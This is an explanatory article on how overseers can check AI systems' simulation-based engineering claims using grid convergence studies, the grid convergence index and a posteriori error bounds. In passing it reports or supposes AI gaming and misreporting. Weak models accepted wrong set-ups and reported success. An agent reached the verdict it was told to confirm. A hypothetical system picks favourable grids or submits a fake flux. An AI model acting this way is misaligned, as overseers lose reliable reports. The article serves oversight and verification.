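# Checking AI claims drawn from simulation with grid convergence and error estimation

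## What does an AI system commit itself to when it argues from a simulation?

Numerical simulation uses a computer to approximately solve the equations that describe a physical system. Engineers rely on it to predict the drag on a wing or the stress in a bridge when an experiment would cost too much or come too late. The equations are continuous, meaning they hold at every point in the system and at every instant. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so the program replaces them with a finite set of equations on a grid and, if the system changes with time, on a sequence of time steps. This replacement, called discretization, makes the problem solvable but introduces an error into almost every answer.

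AI systems now set up and run such simulations, and use the results to argue that a part is strong enough or that one design is better than another. The overseer who must decide whether to accept the argument may be an engineer, a public authority or another program, and often could not have built the simulation. When can such an overseer still judge the result? Journal editors have long faced the same problem with simulations they did not run, and engineers have developed ways to estimate how far a computed number is from the exact solution of the equations, even when nobody knows that solution.

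### One claim from end to end

Suppose an AI system has to show that a steel bracket bolted to a wall can carry a pump without bending permanently. Steel bends permanently when the stress in it, the internal force per unit area, exceeds a limit that depends on the grade of steel. In this example, the limit is 250 megapascals (MPa).

The system first turns the question into equations. In a part at rest, the forces on every small piece of metal balance, which engineers write as ∇·σ + f = 0, where σ is the stress and f is the weight per unit volume. A second law relates stress to deformation, and for small loads on steel the two are proportional. These equations have a definite solution only with boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the surface. Here the bolted face stays still, the pump presses on the shelf with a known force, and nothing touches the rest of the surface.

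The next step is to divide the bracket into a grid. The finite-element method, the usual choice for solid parts, uses small blocks, say 4 mm across, and assumes that displacement varies in some simple way within each one. This gives a large set of algebraic equations for the displacements at the corners of the blocks. A bracket at rest needs no time step, but if the pump could fall onto the shelf, the system would have to choose one. A program called a solver then finds the displacements. In large problems, it often repeatedly improves a first guess until the residual, the amount left over when the current solution is put back into the equations, falls below a tolerance.

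The program computes stresses from the displacements, and the system bases its claim on one number drawn from them, the quantity of interest. Here that is the highest stress anywhere in the bracket, which the program computes as 212 MPa. The system concludes that the peak stress stays below the limit. The margin is 38 MPa, or 18% of the computed peak, so the conclusion holds if the earlier steps together have understated the real peak by less than 38 MPa.

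### Where the errors enter

The gap between the reported stress and the stress in the real bracket splits into three parts:

reported − real = (reported − discrete) + (discrete − exact) + (exact − real)

"Exact" means the peak stress in the exact solution of the continuous equations, and "discrete" means the peak stress in the exact solution of the finite set of equations that replaced them.

The last difference is the modelling error. The real wall gives a little and the bolts squeeze the metal, but the equations above leave out both effects. Errors in the model's geometry count too. For example, the model may have a perfectly sharp inner corner where the designer rounded it off. The equations of elasticity give an infinite stress at a sharp inner corner, so the model has no finite peak stress.

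The middle difference is the discretization error. Stress changes steeply near the bend of the bracket, and blocks 4 mm across smooth over the steepest part. Smaller blocks capture this change more accurately but take more computing time.

The rest of the first difference comes from incomplete iteration and rounding. An iterative solver stops before it has fully converged, and people often judge whether it is close enough by how little the answer changed in the last iteration. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, warns that this misleads when the iteration has slowed or stalled, and recommends using the residual instead. Rounding errors arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. In single precision, a short number format, 3.0 × (1.0/3.0) often comes out as 0.9999999. These errors matter mostly in long time-dependent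 runs and in equations that magnify small disturbances.

A coding mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of the three differences. A program with a bug may solve the discrete equations of a different problem, and refining the grid then leads to the wrong answer. The same thing can happen when the program is correct but the input file gives the force in the wrong units. Even when all three differences are small, the system can infer a false conclusion from the number because it looked up the limit for the wrong grade of steel or left out the load case that matters.

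The differences can partly cancel when they have opposite signs. If the grid understates the peak stress by 20 MPa and the model overstates it by 18 MPa, the reported stress is within 2 MPa of a measurement and looks accurate. This helps explain why the *Journal of Fluids Engineering*'s "Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy" says that reasonable agreement with experimental data does not by itself justify a calculation on a single grid, especially if the model has adjustable parameters.

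### Verification and validation

In engineering, as Roy puts it, verification means solving the chosen equations correctly, and validation means choosing the correct equations. Verification has two branches, one for checking the program and one for checking the individual run.

Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and its most demanding test checks whether errors shrink at the expected rate. One of Roy's examples is heat spreading along a line. A simple scheme advances the temperature by a time step Δt and compares each point with its neighbours at distance Δx. A Taylor expansion shows that this scheme solves the heat equation plus some extra terms, the largest of them proportional to Δt and to (Δx)². Engineers therefore call it first order in time and second order in space. Halving the time step should halve the error from the Δt term, and halving the spacing should quarter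 the error from the (Δx)² term. To check this, the tester runs the program on a problem with a known solution. Complicated equations rarely have known solutions, so testers manufacture them by picking a smooth function, inserting it into the equations, and adding whatever is left over as a source term, so that the function solves the amended equations exactly. The method is very sensitive to mistakes in the discretization, but it requires access to the inside of the program and works best for smooth solutions.

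Solution verification estimates the rounding, iteration and discretization errors in a particular simulation. Roy also includes checking that the right input files were used and that the output was processed correctly. A program needs code verification roughly once for each set of options, but solution verification must be repeated for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones, which for a heavily used AI system means nearly all of them. The result can take three forms of quite different strength. An estimate gives the most likely error, such as −5%. An error band gives a range with a confidence level, such as ±8% with 95% confidence. An error bound gives a range that is guaranteed to contain the error.

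Validation compares the simulation with measurements, and it is the only one of these activities that can expose a modelling error. It has to come last, because an unknown numerical error can hide a modelling error or look like one. None of these activities can detect a wrong limit for the steel, so the overseer has to find that mistake by reading the argument.

### What simulation agents already do

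*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program for simulating fluid flow. Six cooperating language-model agents work from one written request. They plan the files, build a grid or take one from the user, write the inputs, start the run on a local machine or a computing cluster, correct the files if the run fails, and visualize the resulting flow. The system succeeded on 88.2% of 110 test cases, where success means that the case ran. The requests in those tests already specified the solver requirements and simulation parameters. A user who knows less will specify less, leaving more of the numerical choices to the system.

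Specialised machinery of this sort may no longer be necessary. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, gave the same 110 cases to general-purpose coding agents. The best agent, using a newer language model, solved 96.4% of them under a stricter criterion that compares the computed fields with a reference solution. They also found that most other benchmarks in the field check only that the code runs.

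General-purpose agents also run simulations that represent sand as thousands of separate particles. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) asked agents to adjust four parameters of such a model until it reproduced three measured properties of a sand sample under compression. Seven language models each had three sessions without human intervention, and 20 of the 21 sessions reached the targets. In an earlier session, the agent's first run gave a strength five times too high. The agent checked its records, found that the side walls had hit a speed limit, and declared the run invalid. People had fixed the number of particles, the targets and the tolerances beforehand. But in 11 of the 21 sessions, the agents wrote their own code to control the walls instead of using the engine's, so any earlier verification of the engine did not cover that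 code.

### Discretization commitments

A discretization commitment is a numerical choice that an AI system states and that an overseer can hold it to. Journals have asked human authors for such statements for decades. The Journal of Fluids Engineering issued its first rules in 1986, and the journals of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) followed in 1994. AIAA's *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy* separates numerical accuracy from modelling assumptions. The same distinction applies here, because a system can honour every commitment below and still have chosen the wrong equations. The following list gives the commitments for the bracket and similar cases.

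- The grid family, meaning a rule that produces finer and finer grids: blocks of 4 mm, then 2 mm, then 1 mm, each grid made by splitting the blocks of the one before. A single grid leaves an overseer nothing to compare it with.
- The time step, and how the system controls it. AIAA accepts either a stated limit on the estimated error per step or repeated runs with significantly different steps.
- The scheme and its expected order, at the boundaries as well as in the interior. The Journal of Fluids Engineering does not accept the name of a general method with a reference to a textbook, and it treats schemes that switch between first and second order as first order unless the author shows that the artificial smearing they cause is harmless. A stated order matters to an overseer because the runs can contradict it.
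- The solver tolerance. The journal's recommended procedure wants residuals to fall by a factor of at least a thousand, and preferably ten thousand, before anyone estimates the discretization error, and adds that even this does not always suffice.
- The quantity of interest, with the place, the moment and any averaging spelled out. It should be a quantity on which the conclusion really depends.

The last item takes more thought than it seems to. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra reshape a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open, to lower the strain in its 60 bends within fifteen simulations. A single peak strain depends strongly on the grid, so they scored each design by the 90th percentile over the bends. They also measured how much the score changed when they rebuilt and regridded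 practically the same design, and counted two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004, about 2.5% of the original score. That threshold accounts for the scatter between grids of similar fineness, but not for any error common to all of them.

Their limit on how much the stent may shorten as it expands shows the problem with a loosely worded quantity. In trial calls, a model told that the part was a stent made it longer in two of three answers, which reduces the shortening as a percentage without improving the design. The researchers wrote the limit in millimetres instead.

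### Why state them before the result

Suppose the bracket's three grids give stresses of 212, 231 and 244 MPa. All three are below the 250 MPa limit, and reporting only the first would not be a lie. But the stress rises by 19 MPa and then 13 MPa, and if further steps keep shrinking in that proportion, it will settle near 272 MPa, well above the limit. A system that committed beforehand to reporting all three grids has to show this trend, whereas one that chooses afterwards can stop at a grid that gives a favourable result. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a run that gives the expected answer attracts less scrutiny than one that does not.

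Researchers who use simulation to compare statistical methods know this problem well. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends registering the protocol in advance, so that readers can tell findings that tested a prediction from findings that emerged during the work. AI systems make the problem more serious because they can try many variants with little effort. The direct evidence comes from data analysis, where the choices concern variables and statistical models instead of grids. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposite prior beliefs explored different analyses of the same data and often reached opposite conclusions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a coding agent that supported a hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under neutral instructions and in 18 of 20 when told to confirm it. The agent's numerical estimates barely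 changed, but it drew different verdicts from them, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from ten to two.

Those figures also show the limits of a stated rule. Twelve of the 20 confirming runs had no explicit criterion for a verdict, so at least six of the 18 favourable verdicts came from the eight runs that did. Even when there is a stated rule, an overseer has to compare the verdict with it.

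An AI system can make trial runs before it commits itself, but it has to commit before the runs that support its claim, and it has to label any later changes. The agent that worked on the sand made eighteen small trials before its first full simulation, as good engineers do. Starostina and colleagues fixed the objective, the limits and the tolerances before the first call to the model. They reported any reading chosen later beside the original one and labelled it as a later choice. People also wrote the simulation set-up, because in a simpler exercise the weakest models had accepted set-ups that measured the wrong quantity and had reported success. The agent in that study proposed shapes and read the results but never operated the solver, and a failed run still counted toward its limit of fifteen simulations, so it could not test designs in secret and submit only the flattering ones.

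## How does a grid convergence study turn several runs into an error estimate?

The bracket's three stresses of 212, 231 and 244 MPa seemed to be converging on about 272 MPa. A grid convergence study replaces that guess with a calculation. The engineer repeats one simulation on systematically finer grids, changing nothing else, and uses the change in the quantity of interest between runs to estimate how far the finest run's result is from the exact solution. Lewis Fry Richardson first did this in 1910, for the stresses in a masonry dam. *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs* (Weinmeister and Sanjaya, 2024) sets out the form engineers use now.

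### Richardson extrapolation

Let h be the grid spacing and f(h) the value that the simulation gives on that grid. For a smooth solution, a Taylor expansion gives the discretization error as a series of powers of h. On fine enough grids the lowest power outweighs all the others, which leaves

f(h) ≈ f_exact + C·h^p

Here f_exact is the value for the exact solution of the continuous equations, C is an unknown constant that depends on the problem, and p is the order of the scheme. The asymptotic range is the range of spacings where this one term dominates.

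Now take a fine grid with spacing h and result f₁, and a coarser grid with spacing r·h and result f₂. The number r is the refinement ratio. Writing the formula once for each grid and subtracting removes f_exact:

f₂ − f₁ = C·h^p·(r^p − 1)

The product C·h^p is the error in the fine-grid result, so dividing gives that error, and subtracting it from f₁ gives an estimate of the exact value:

error in f₁ ≈ (f₂ − f₁) / (r^p − 1)

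f_exact ≈ f₁ − (f₂ − f₁) / (r^p − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation. It needs a value for p, and a third grid can supply one. If the third spacing is r²·h, the model makes f₃ − f₂ exactly r^p times as large as f₂ − f₁, so

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The result is the observed order, as opposed to the formal order that the scheme should have on paper.

Suppose three runs, with the spacing doubled each time, give 10.10 on the fine grid, 10.40 on the medium grid and 11.60 on the coarse grid. The differences are 0.30 and 1.20, and their ratio is 4, or 2², so the observed order is 2. The error in the fine-grid result is 0.30/(4 − 1) = 0.10, and the extrapolated value is 10.00. Measured from 10.00, the three errors are 0.10, 0.40 and 1.60. The error quadruples each time the spacing doubles, as it should for a second-order scheme.

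Real grids usually have irregular cells or unequal refinement ratios. For irregular cells, the Journal of Fluids Engineering procedure takes h as the cube root of the average cell volume, and for unequal ratios it finds p by repeated substitution. It also recommends ratios above 1.3, a figure based on experience. In one of its examples, fluid flows over a step and reattaches to the floor downstream. The computed dimensionless distance to reattachment is 5.863 on a grid of 4,500 cells, 5.972 on 8,000 and 6.063 on 18,000. These results give an observed order of 1.53 and an extrapolated distance of about 6.17.

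### The grid convergence index

Engineers seldom report the extrapolated value itself, because it depends entirely on the one-term model. Roache (1994), in *Perspective*, proposed using the extrapolation to put a band around the fine-grid result instead. The grid convergence index, or GCI, is the estimated error times a safety factor F:

GCI = F·|f₂ − f₁| / (r^p − 1)

The error band is the estimated error in the finest-grid result, f₁, multiplied by a safety factor, and people usually quote it as a percentage of f₁. Roache's factor is 1.25 when there are three or more grids and the observed order of convergence is close to the formal one. In the example, the band is ±1.25 × 0.10 = ±0.125, or about 1.2% of 10.10, and runs from 9.975 to 10.225. With only two grids, the engineer can't compute an observed order, so they assume the formal one and use a factor of 3. The two finer runs alone would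 give a band of ±3 × 0.10 = ±0.30, or 3.0%.

That 0.30 is also the raw difference between the two runs, and the factor of 3 comes from that difference. In *Comments on the Third Lisbon V&V Workshop*, Roache (2008) recalls asking some 200 practitioners what gave them confidence. They cited the change in the result when the grid is doubled under a second-order method. The estimated error is then a third of the change, so a band as wide as the change needs a factor of 3.

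With other refinement ratios, the raw change can be badly misleading. Roache gives the example of a first-order method run on grids with 100 and 99 cells in each direction. The refinement ratio is 100/99, so the estimated error is 99 times the change between the runs. An overseer can therefore learn very little from a report that the answer "changed by less than 1%" on a finer grid without knowing how much finer it was. Roache also compares a 3% change from a first-order method with r = 1.5 and a 6% change from a second-order method with r = 2. On a common scale, the first becomes 18% and the second stays at 6%, so the study with the smaller change is less accurate.

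For the bracket, the differences of 19 and 13 MPa give an observed order of only 0.55 and an estimated error of 28 MPa. Even with the lenient factor of 1.25, the band is 244 ± 35 MPa, which includes the 250 MPa limit, so the results no longer support the claim that the bracket holds. Without the coarsest grid, the two finer grids and an assumed order of 2 would give a band of 244 ± 13 MPa, whose upper end is 15 MPa below the extrapolated stress.

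The index is still in regular use. *Mixing of miscible liquids* (2026), a study of stirred tanks, reports a numerical uncertainty of 2.39% in the stirrer's power draw, estimated from three grids.

### What an overseer can redo

This arithmetic doesn't require the solver, the grid files or a large computer. Roache pointed out in 1994 that editors and reviewers could apply the formulas afterwards, "even if authors are reluctant to do so". An overseer of an AI system can likewise recompute the order, the extrapolated value and the band from three reported values and the refinement ratio. If the refinement ratio is constant, the error in f₁ can also be calculated without logarithms as (f₂ − f₁)² / (f₃ − 2f₂ + f₁), a formula Roache derived in 2008. For the example, this gives 0.09/0.90 = 0.10.

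The overseer can't tell from the three numbers whether simulations produced them. Anyone could make up 10.10, 10.40 and 11.60, and the arithmetic would still work out perfectly. The overseer has to trust the runs or repeat some of them. The coarse run is the obvious one to repeat, since in three dimensions it has 1/64 as many cells as the fine one.

### Are the grids fine enough?

All of these formulas presuppose the asymptotic range. A widely used tutorial on a NASA website, NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, offers a test for it. Compute one index from the fine and medium grids and another from the medium and coarse grids, both as percentages. In the asymptotic range the coarser index should be r^p times the finer one, so the quotient

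GCI₂₃ / (r^p·GCI₁₂)

should be close to 1. In the tutorial's own example, which concerns the pressure that an engine inlet recovers, the observed order is 1.79 and the quotient is 1.002. The tutorial concludes that the runs are well within the asymptotic range.

The quotient is a much weaker test than it looks if p comes from the same three runs, because f₃ − f₂ then equals r^p times f₂ − f₁ by construction. The quotient reduces to f₁/f₂, which is near 1 whenever the two finer runs roughly agree. For the bracket, the quotient is 244/231 = 1.06, which would pass even though the observed order is 0.55.

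Comparing the observed order with the formal order is more informative. According to the Journal of Fluids Engineering, agreement is a good sign that the grids are in the asymptotic range, but disagreement does not necessarily make a calculation unsatisfactory. Agreement on three grids can also be luck. The model has three unknowns, so it will fit any three values that approach one another steadily, which leaves no data to test it. A fourth grid provides a test. In the example, halving the finest spacing again should give 10.025, and an AI system could state that prediction before making the run. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for verifying flow simulations, as summarized by Weinmeister and Sanjaya, it likewise takes four grids to show that the order is constant.

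They also show that a small change in one run can greatly alter the observed order. In an invented valve problem, three grids refined by a factor of 1.3 give pressure losses of 10, 12 and 13.2 kPa, and the observed order is 1.95. If the middle value is 12.2 instead, the order rises to 3, which is higher than a second-order program should produce. The fine-grid band falls from 2.25 to 1.04 kPa, so changing one run by less than 2% makes the result look about twice as certain. They accept an observed order only if it lies between 0.5 and the formal order, with a 5% allowance at the top, and otherwise require another grid.

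Some engineers conclude that it is better not to use the observed order. Atkins (2018), in *Convergence Analysis of Turbulent Flow Solutions*, analysed results for the same airfoil from three established programs, all formally second order. Total drag converged at second order in all three, but for friction drag the three finest grids gave an order of about 3 in one program and about 1 in another. Atkins recommends extrapolating with the design order wherever it is known. Weinmeister and Sanjaya hold that it is rarely known, because corners, shocks and switches inside the scheme reduce the order that a real problem achieves. Showing that a program reaches its formal order on separate test problems therefore does not show what order it will achieve on a real one.

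The bracket example supports the second view. With the formal order, its estimated error would be about 4 MPa instead of 28. Atkins's advice is probably sound for smooth flows on good grids, but an overseer who knows only the three numbers can't tell whether those conditions hold. A large gap between the observed and formal orders is therefore a reason to ask for another run rather than pick whichever order gives the narrower band.

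The formula gives no observed order when the result goes up on one refinement and down on the next, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. The Journal of Fluids Engineering procedure then uses the absolute value and calls for authors to report how often this happened. NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource is stricter and gives no index in such cases, according to its *uncertainty summary*.

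### Variants and what they repair

The plain index is flawed because its error band can shrink when the coarse run gets worse. Suppose the coarse run in the example had given 12.80 instead of 11.60. The differences would then be 0.30 and 2.40, the observed order would be 3, and the estimated error would be 0.30/7 = 0.043. The band would shrink from 0.125 to 0.054.

Xing and Stern (2010), in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, repair this by letting the safety factor depend on P, the observed order divided by the formal order:

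F = 2.45 − 0.85·P, if P is at most 1

F = 16.4·P − 14.8, if P is above 1

At P = 1 the factor is 1.6, so the original example gets a band of 0.16. With the worse coarse run, P is 1.5, the factor is 9.8, and the band widens to 0.42. The steep second line makes up for an error estimate that has become too small.

A milder repair caps the observed order at the formal one. Oberkampf and Roy combine a cap with a safety factor that depends on the observed order. For a second-order scheme, the factor is 1.25 if the observed order lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and 3 otherwise. The drawback is that the factor jumps at the edges of that interval, so a little noise there can multiply the error band by 2.4 or more.

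Values at single points in a flow scatter far more than totals such as drag. In one of the Journal of Fluids Engineering samples, observed orders at points along a velocity profile range from 0.012 to 8.47. With four or more grids, an engineer can reduce the influence of any single run by using a least-squares fit, which chooses f_exact, C and p to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the model and the runs. Eça and Hoekstra (2014), in *A procedure for the estimation of the numerical uncertainty of CFD calculations*, fit four different error expansions this way and select among them by the scatter each fit leaves. If the fitted order is implausibly high or low, the procedure falls back on expansions with fixed powers, such as h or h². The safety factor is 1.25 if the order is plausible and the scatter is small, and 3 otherwise. Xing and Stern object that four solutions are often too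 expensive for industry, and that fitting a convergence model to runs that diverge is hard to justify.

An overseer should care which variant an AI system uses, because the same runs can give very different bands. Xing and Stern computed the resistance of a ship's hull on seven grids, the finest with 8.1 million points. One set of three grids gave an uncertainty of 1.07% with the plain index and 8.30% with their own factor. The choice of grids mattered even more, with the plain index ranging from 0.36% to 54.7% across the six sets that converged steadily. Most of those sets used a refinement ratio of only 1.19, which makes the observed order very sensitive to small disturbances. A system should therefore commit to both the formula and the grids beforehand.

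### How often do the bands contain the true error?

Researchers test a band on problems whose exact answer they know, either from a formula or from a far finer computation. They compute the band from ordinary grids and count how often the true error falls inside it.

Xing and Stern collected 339 sets of three grids from 17 published studies of fluids, heat and structures. Of these sets, 329 converged steadily. The plain index with a factor of 1.25 contained the true error in 83.9% of those 329. The rate was 92.6% for cases close to the formal order (P between 0.9 and 1.1), but only 45% for the 60 cases with P above 1.1, because of the flaw described above. Xing and Stern's own factor reached 97.0% overall. However, they had chosen its coefficients as the smallest values that met their targets on this same collection, so a high rate there was almost guaranteed.

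Phillips and Roy (2014) ran a more independent test in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*. They used three second-order flow programs on problems with exact solutions, plus a turbulent flow over a flat plate for which a very fine run served as the reference. The solvers iterated until the residuals reached the limits of machine precision, so almost all the remaining error was discretization error. They compared the band for quantities such as pressure and velocity with the true error at every shared grid point, including points where the values oscillated or diverged. That gave about 1.6 million comparisons in 777 data sets.

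| Band | Xing and Stern, 329 sets of grids | Phillips and Roy, 1.6 million local values |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson estimate with no safety factor | – | 49.8% |
| GCI, factor 1.25 | 83.9% | – |
| GCI, factor 1.25, order capped at the formal order | 90.3% | – |
| GCI from two grids, factor 3 | – | 95.2% |
| GCI, factor switching between 1.25 and 3 | – | 95.8% |
| Factor that varies with P | 97.0% | 97.5% |
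| Least squares over four grids (2010 version) | – | 97.0% |

The 49.8% in the top row shows why the safety factor is needed. Without it, the error estimate itself is the band, and the neglected terms put the true error outside that band about half the time. The test also supports the factor that varies with P, using data that weren't used to choose its coefficients, though Phillips and Roy had to add a rule for very low and undefined orders.

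The 1.6 million comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because errors at neighbouring points are related and 555 of the 777 data sets come from a single program solving manufactured problems. Phillips and Roy call their flows simple and ask for tests on more realistic ones. They also measured how wide the bands were, since a factor of 1,000 would contain nearly every error but make the bands too wide to be useful. The least-squares bands were the widest, while the factor that varies with P gave similar coverage with narrower bands.

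A 2017 ASME workshop came closer to ordinary engineering. The organizers supplied results for six flows, three over a flat plate and three around an airfoil, with three turbulence models and at least nine levels of grid. Participants only applied their preferred procedure to these results. *Assessment of Discretization Uncertainty Estimators Based on Grid Refinement Studies* (Eça, Vaz and colleagues, 2021) later compared nine procedures on the same data, using reference values from much finer grids. The grids differed in how finely they resolved the flow near the wall, so the results converged well in some cases and badly in others. None of the nine procedures gave uncertainty estimates that contained the error 95 times in 100, though Eça and colleagues still regard the procedures as useful, even outside the asymptotic range. This test most resembles what an AI system would face on a practical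 flow problem, and the best rates in the table did not carry over to it.

Another test gave much better results, on a much easier problem. *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (Bect, Zio and colleagues, 2021) computed how far a loaded beam bends for 54 combinations of height and material. With three grids and the cautious factor of 3, the error band given by the index contained the exact displacement for every beam, at all four positions checked. But the 54 beams are versions of one smooth problem that converges cleanly at second order.

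### What "95%" means

Three runs can't prove that the GCI is a 95% band in the statistical sense, though engineers often describe it that way. A proof would need a limit on the terms that the one-term model leaves out, and the runs don't provide one because infinitely many curves pass through the same three points and reach different values at h = 0. The error in a single deterministic run is also fixed, not random, so the band either contains it or doesn't.

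Roache explains the 95% as the share of cases in which the band includes the true error. He thinks supporting such a claim takes about 100 cases from many different problems, and he would count anything from 89% to 99% as a success. Xing and Stern complain that the usual evidence for the factor of 1.25, more than 500 cases from dozens of groups, had no published statistical analysis.

So the figure applies to an AI system only to the extent that its simulations resemble those in the tests, which specialists set up with care. Even if the 95% held exactly, an overseer who accepted a thousand such bands should expect about fifty to miss. The 45% rate for high observed orders shows that misses are concentrated where the model fits badly, and the overseer can look for those cases by recomputing the order.

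Statisticians have tried to replace the hit rate with a real probability. They treat the unknown curve f(h) as random, assume in advance how such curves tend to behave near h = 0, and use the runs to narrow down the possibilities. Bect and colleagues tried 23 versions of this on their beams, each needing about as much computing as the GCI. Every version was meant to give bands that contain the exact value with 99.9% probability. A few gave bands that were narrower than the GCI's and still contained the exact value nearly every time. Others gave bands that were far too wide, or narrow bands that often missed it. The probability is reliable only if the assumption about the curve is good. *Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a statistical model built to reproduce Richardson's formula exactly gives an uncertainty of zero.

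The statistical approach does have one advantage for simulations with several numerical settings. An AI system may choose a time step and solver tolerances as well as a grid, and each contributes its own error. The traditional approach is to refine each setting separately and add the indices, as NPARC Alliance suggests for grid directions and time. In *Sparse Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation*, Oates, Howey and Karvonen (2026) extrapolate all the settings to zero together. The guarantees for an earlier version of their method required at least 64 runs for two settings and about 20 billion for four. The new version needs far fewer because it assumes that only a few error terms matter in practice. Oates and colleagues found that this held for every simulator they examined, but for a new one they treat it as a hypothesis to check against the runs.

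## How can the error of a single run be bounded from the solution itself?

The grid convergence index needs at least two runs, and its 95% figure is based on past experience. With only one run, an engineer can instead put the computed solution back into the continuous equations, measure the residual, and work out how large an error could have produced it. For some equations, this gives an a posteriori error bound, an upper limit on the error that holds on any grid, however coarse.

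### From the residual to the error

Take the equation 0.001·x = 1 and suppose that a program returns x = 990. Putting 990 back gives 0.99, so the residual is 0.01. The error e must then satisfy 0.001·e = 0.01, which makes it 10. The equation has magnified the residual by a factor of 1,000, and that factor, the stability constant, depends on the equation and not on the program. For differential equations the relation has the same form:

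error ≤ stability constant × residual

A solver tolerance limits the residual of the discrete equations, which can reach zero even on a very coarse grid. The residual of the continuous equations remains nonzero because it reflects the discretization error.

Evaluating the residual takes little computation, since each cell needs only its own values and those of its neighbours, but the stability constant depends on the whole problem. For example, a metal rod hanging between two fixed ends under its own weight has a displacement u that satisfies −u″ = 1, in units where its stiffness and weight per unit length are both 1. If a smooth approximation leaves a residual of at most R at every point of a rod of length ℓ, its error is at most ℓ²R/8. Doubling the length quadruples the constant, ℓ²/8, although the calculation within each cell stays the same. For a complicated part or a nonlinear equation,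 the constant is often unknown.

Residual estimators bound the error by an unknown constant times the residual, which measures how far the computed solution is from satisfying the equations. Flux-based bounds use a second field to make that constant equal to one. Dual-weighted residuals replace the constant with a computed sensitivity of the quantity of interest to the residual.

### Residual estimators

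Let the rod have length 1. The exact displacement is x(1 − x)/2, and the stress, here equal to the slope u′, is 1/2 − x. With four linear finite elements of equal length, the computed displacement is linear on each element, so the computed stress is constant on each, with values 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8. The energy error is the square root of the integral of the squared stress error. On each element the stress error runs from 1/8 to −1/8, and its square integrates to 1/768. The total over four elements is 1/192, so the energy error is about 0.0722.

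Babuška and Rheinboldt began the work on residual error estimators in 1978, and Verfürth later developed it in detail. These estimators measure the load that the computed stress does not balance inside each cell and the jump in stress between neighboring cells. They weight both by the cell size and add up the squares. The energy error is at most a constant C times the square root of that sum.

On the rod, the stress is constant within each element and balances none of the load there, so the leftover is 1. Multiplying it by the element length gives 0.25. In one dimension, the proof does not need the jumps, and C is known to be 1/π. The bound is therefore 0.0796, which is 10% above the true error. In two or three dimensions, C depends on the shapes of the cells and can grow without limit as they flatten.

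Engineers often set the constant C in a residual estimate to 1. Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026) did this in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* on a series of good and bad grids. They overestimated the error by factors of 5.5 to 10.4, so no single calibration would have suited every grid. Some versions of the estimate have a computable constant, but it still depends on cell shape. Without that constant, an overseer can use a residual estimate to see where the error is concentrated, but not to decide whether a margin of 18% is enough.

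### Flux-based bounds

In 1947, Prager and Synge found a way to remove the unknown constant. Besides the computed displacement, their method needs a stress field q that exactly balances the load. For the rod this means q′ + 1 = 0, the one-dimensional form of the bracket's equation ∇·σ + f = 0. The field q does not have to come from any displacement. Mathematicians call q a flux because in heat problems it is the flow of heat.

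Write ‖·‖ for the root of the integral of the square, and let v be any continuous displacement that is zero at both ends. Prager and Synge's identity is

‖q − v′‖² = ‖q − u′‖² + ‖u′ − v′‖²

The proof consists of writing q − v′ as (q − u′) + (u′ − v′) and expanding the square, which gives the two terms on the right plus twice the integral of (q − u′)(u′ − v′). Both q and u′ balance the same load, so q − u′ is a constant. The integral of u′ − v′ is the change in u − v from one end to the other, which is zero because both displacements are zero at the ends. The cross term is therefore zero, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

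The last term is the squared energy error, and the first term on the right can't be negative. So the energy error is at most ‖q − v′‖, which contains only known quantities.

Suppose an AI system submits the four-element solution with the flux q = 1/2 − x + 0.05. The overseer differentiates q and gets −1, so q balances the load. Subtracting the computed stress from q, squaring the difference and integrating gives 0.05² + 1/192 = 0.00771. The error bound is the square root, 0.0878. The effectivity index, the estimated error divided by the true error, is 0.0878/0.0722 = 1.22.

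The extra 0.05 is a mistake in the flux that only loosens the bound. A mistake of 0.5 would give a bound of 0.505 and an index of 7.0. No flux that balances the load can give a bound below 0.0722, so the overseer doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it. If a system submits several fluxes, the overseer can keep the smallest bound. A system could try to cheat by submitting the computed stress as the flux, which would make the difference zero. The first check rejects this because the computed stress is constant on each element and doesn't balance the load.

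In two and three dimensions, finding a flux that balances a complicated load at every point is usually impossible in practice. Ern and Vohralík, among others, developed a version of the bound that requires balance only on average over each cell and adds a term for the remaining imbalance. For any convex cell, the constant in that term is at most the cell diameter divided by π. The term is small but necessary. In one of Chouly and colleagues' runs, the full bound was 0.05540 and the true error was 0.05451, but without the term the bound would have been slightly below the true error.

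The program can build the flux from many small independent problems, one around each grid point. In Chouly and colleagues' two-dimensional runs, each problem had at most 43 unknowns. The overseer then checks that the flux leaving each cell matches the load inside it. In the main runs by Chouly and colleagues, the relative mismatch stayed below one part in a billion. A strict proof would also have to enclose rounding errors like these, for instance with interval arithmetic.

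They compared four estimators on problems with known solutions. The recovery estimator, one of the two additions, smooths the computed gradient and uses the change as its error estimate. The other addition, the Bank–Weiser estimator, solves a small problem in each cell. The table gives effectivity indices, where a value below 1 means the estimator underestimated the error.

| Test | Flux bound | Residual, C = 1 | Recovery | Bank–Weiser |
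|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth solution, regular grid | 1.03 | 5.63 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Same, with one needle-shaped cell | 1.03 | 5.64 | 0.99 | 2.66 |
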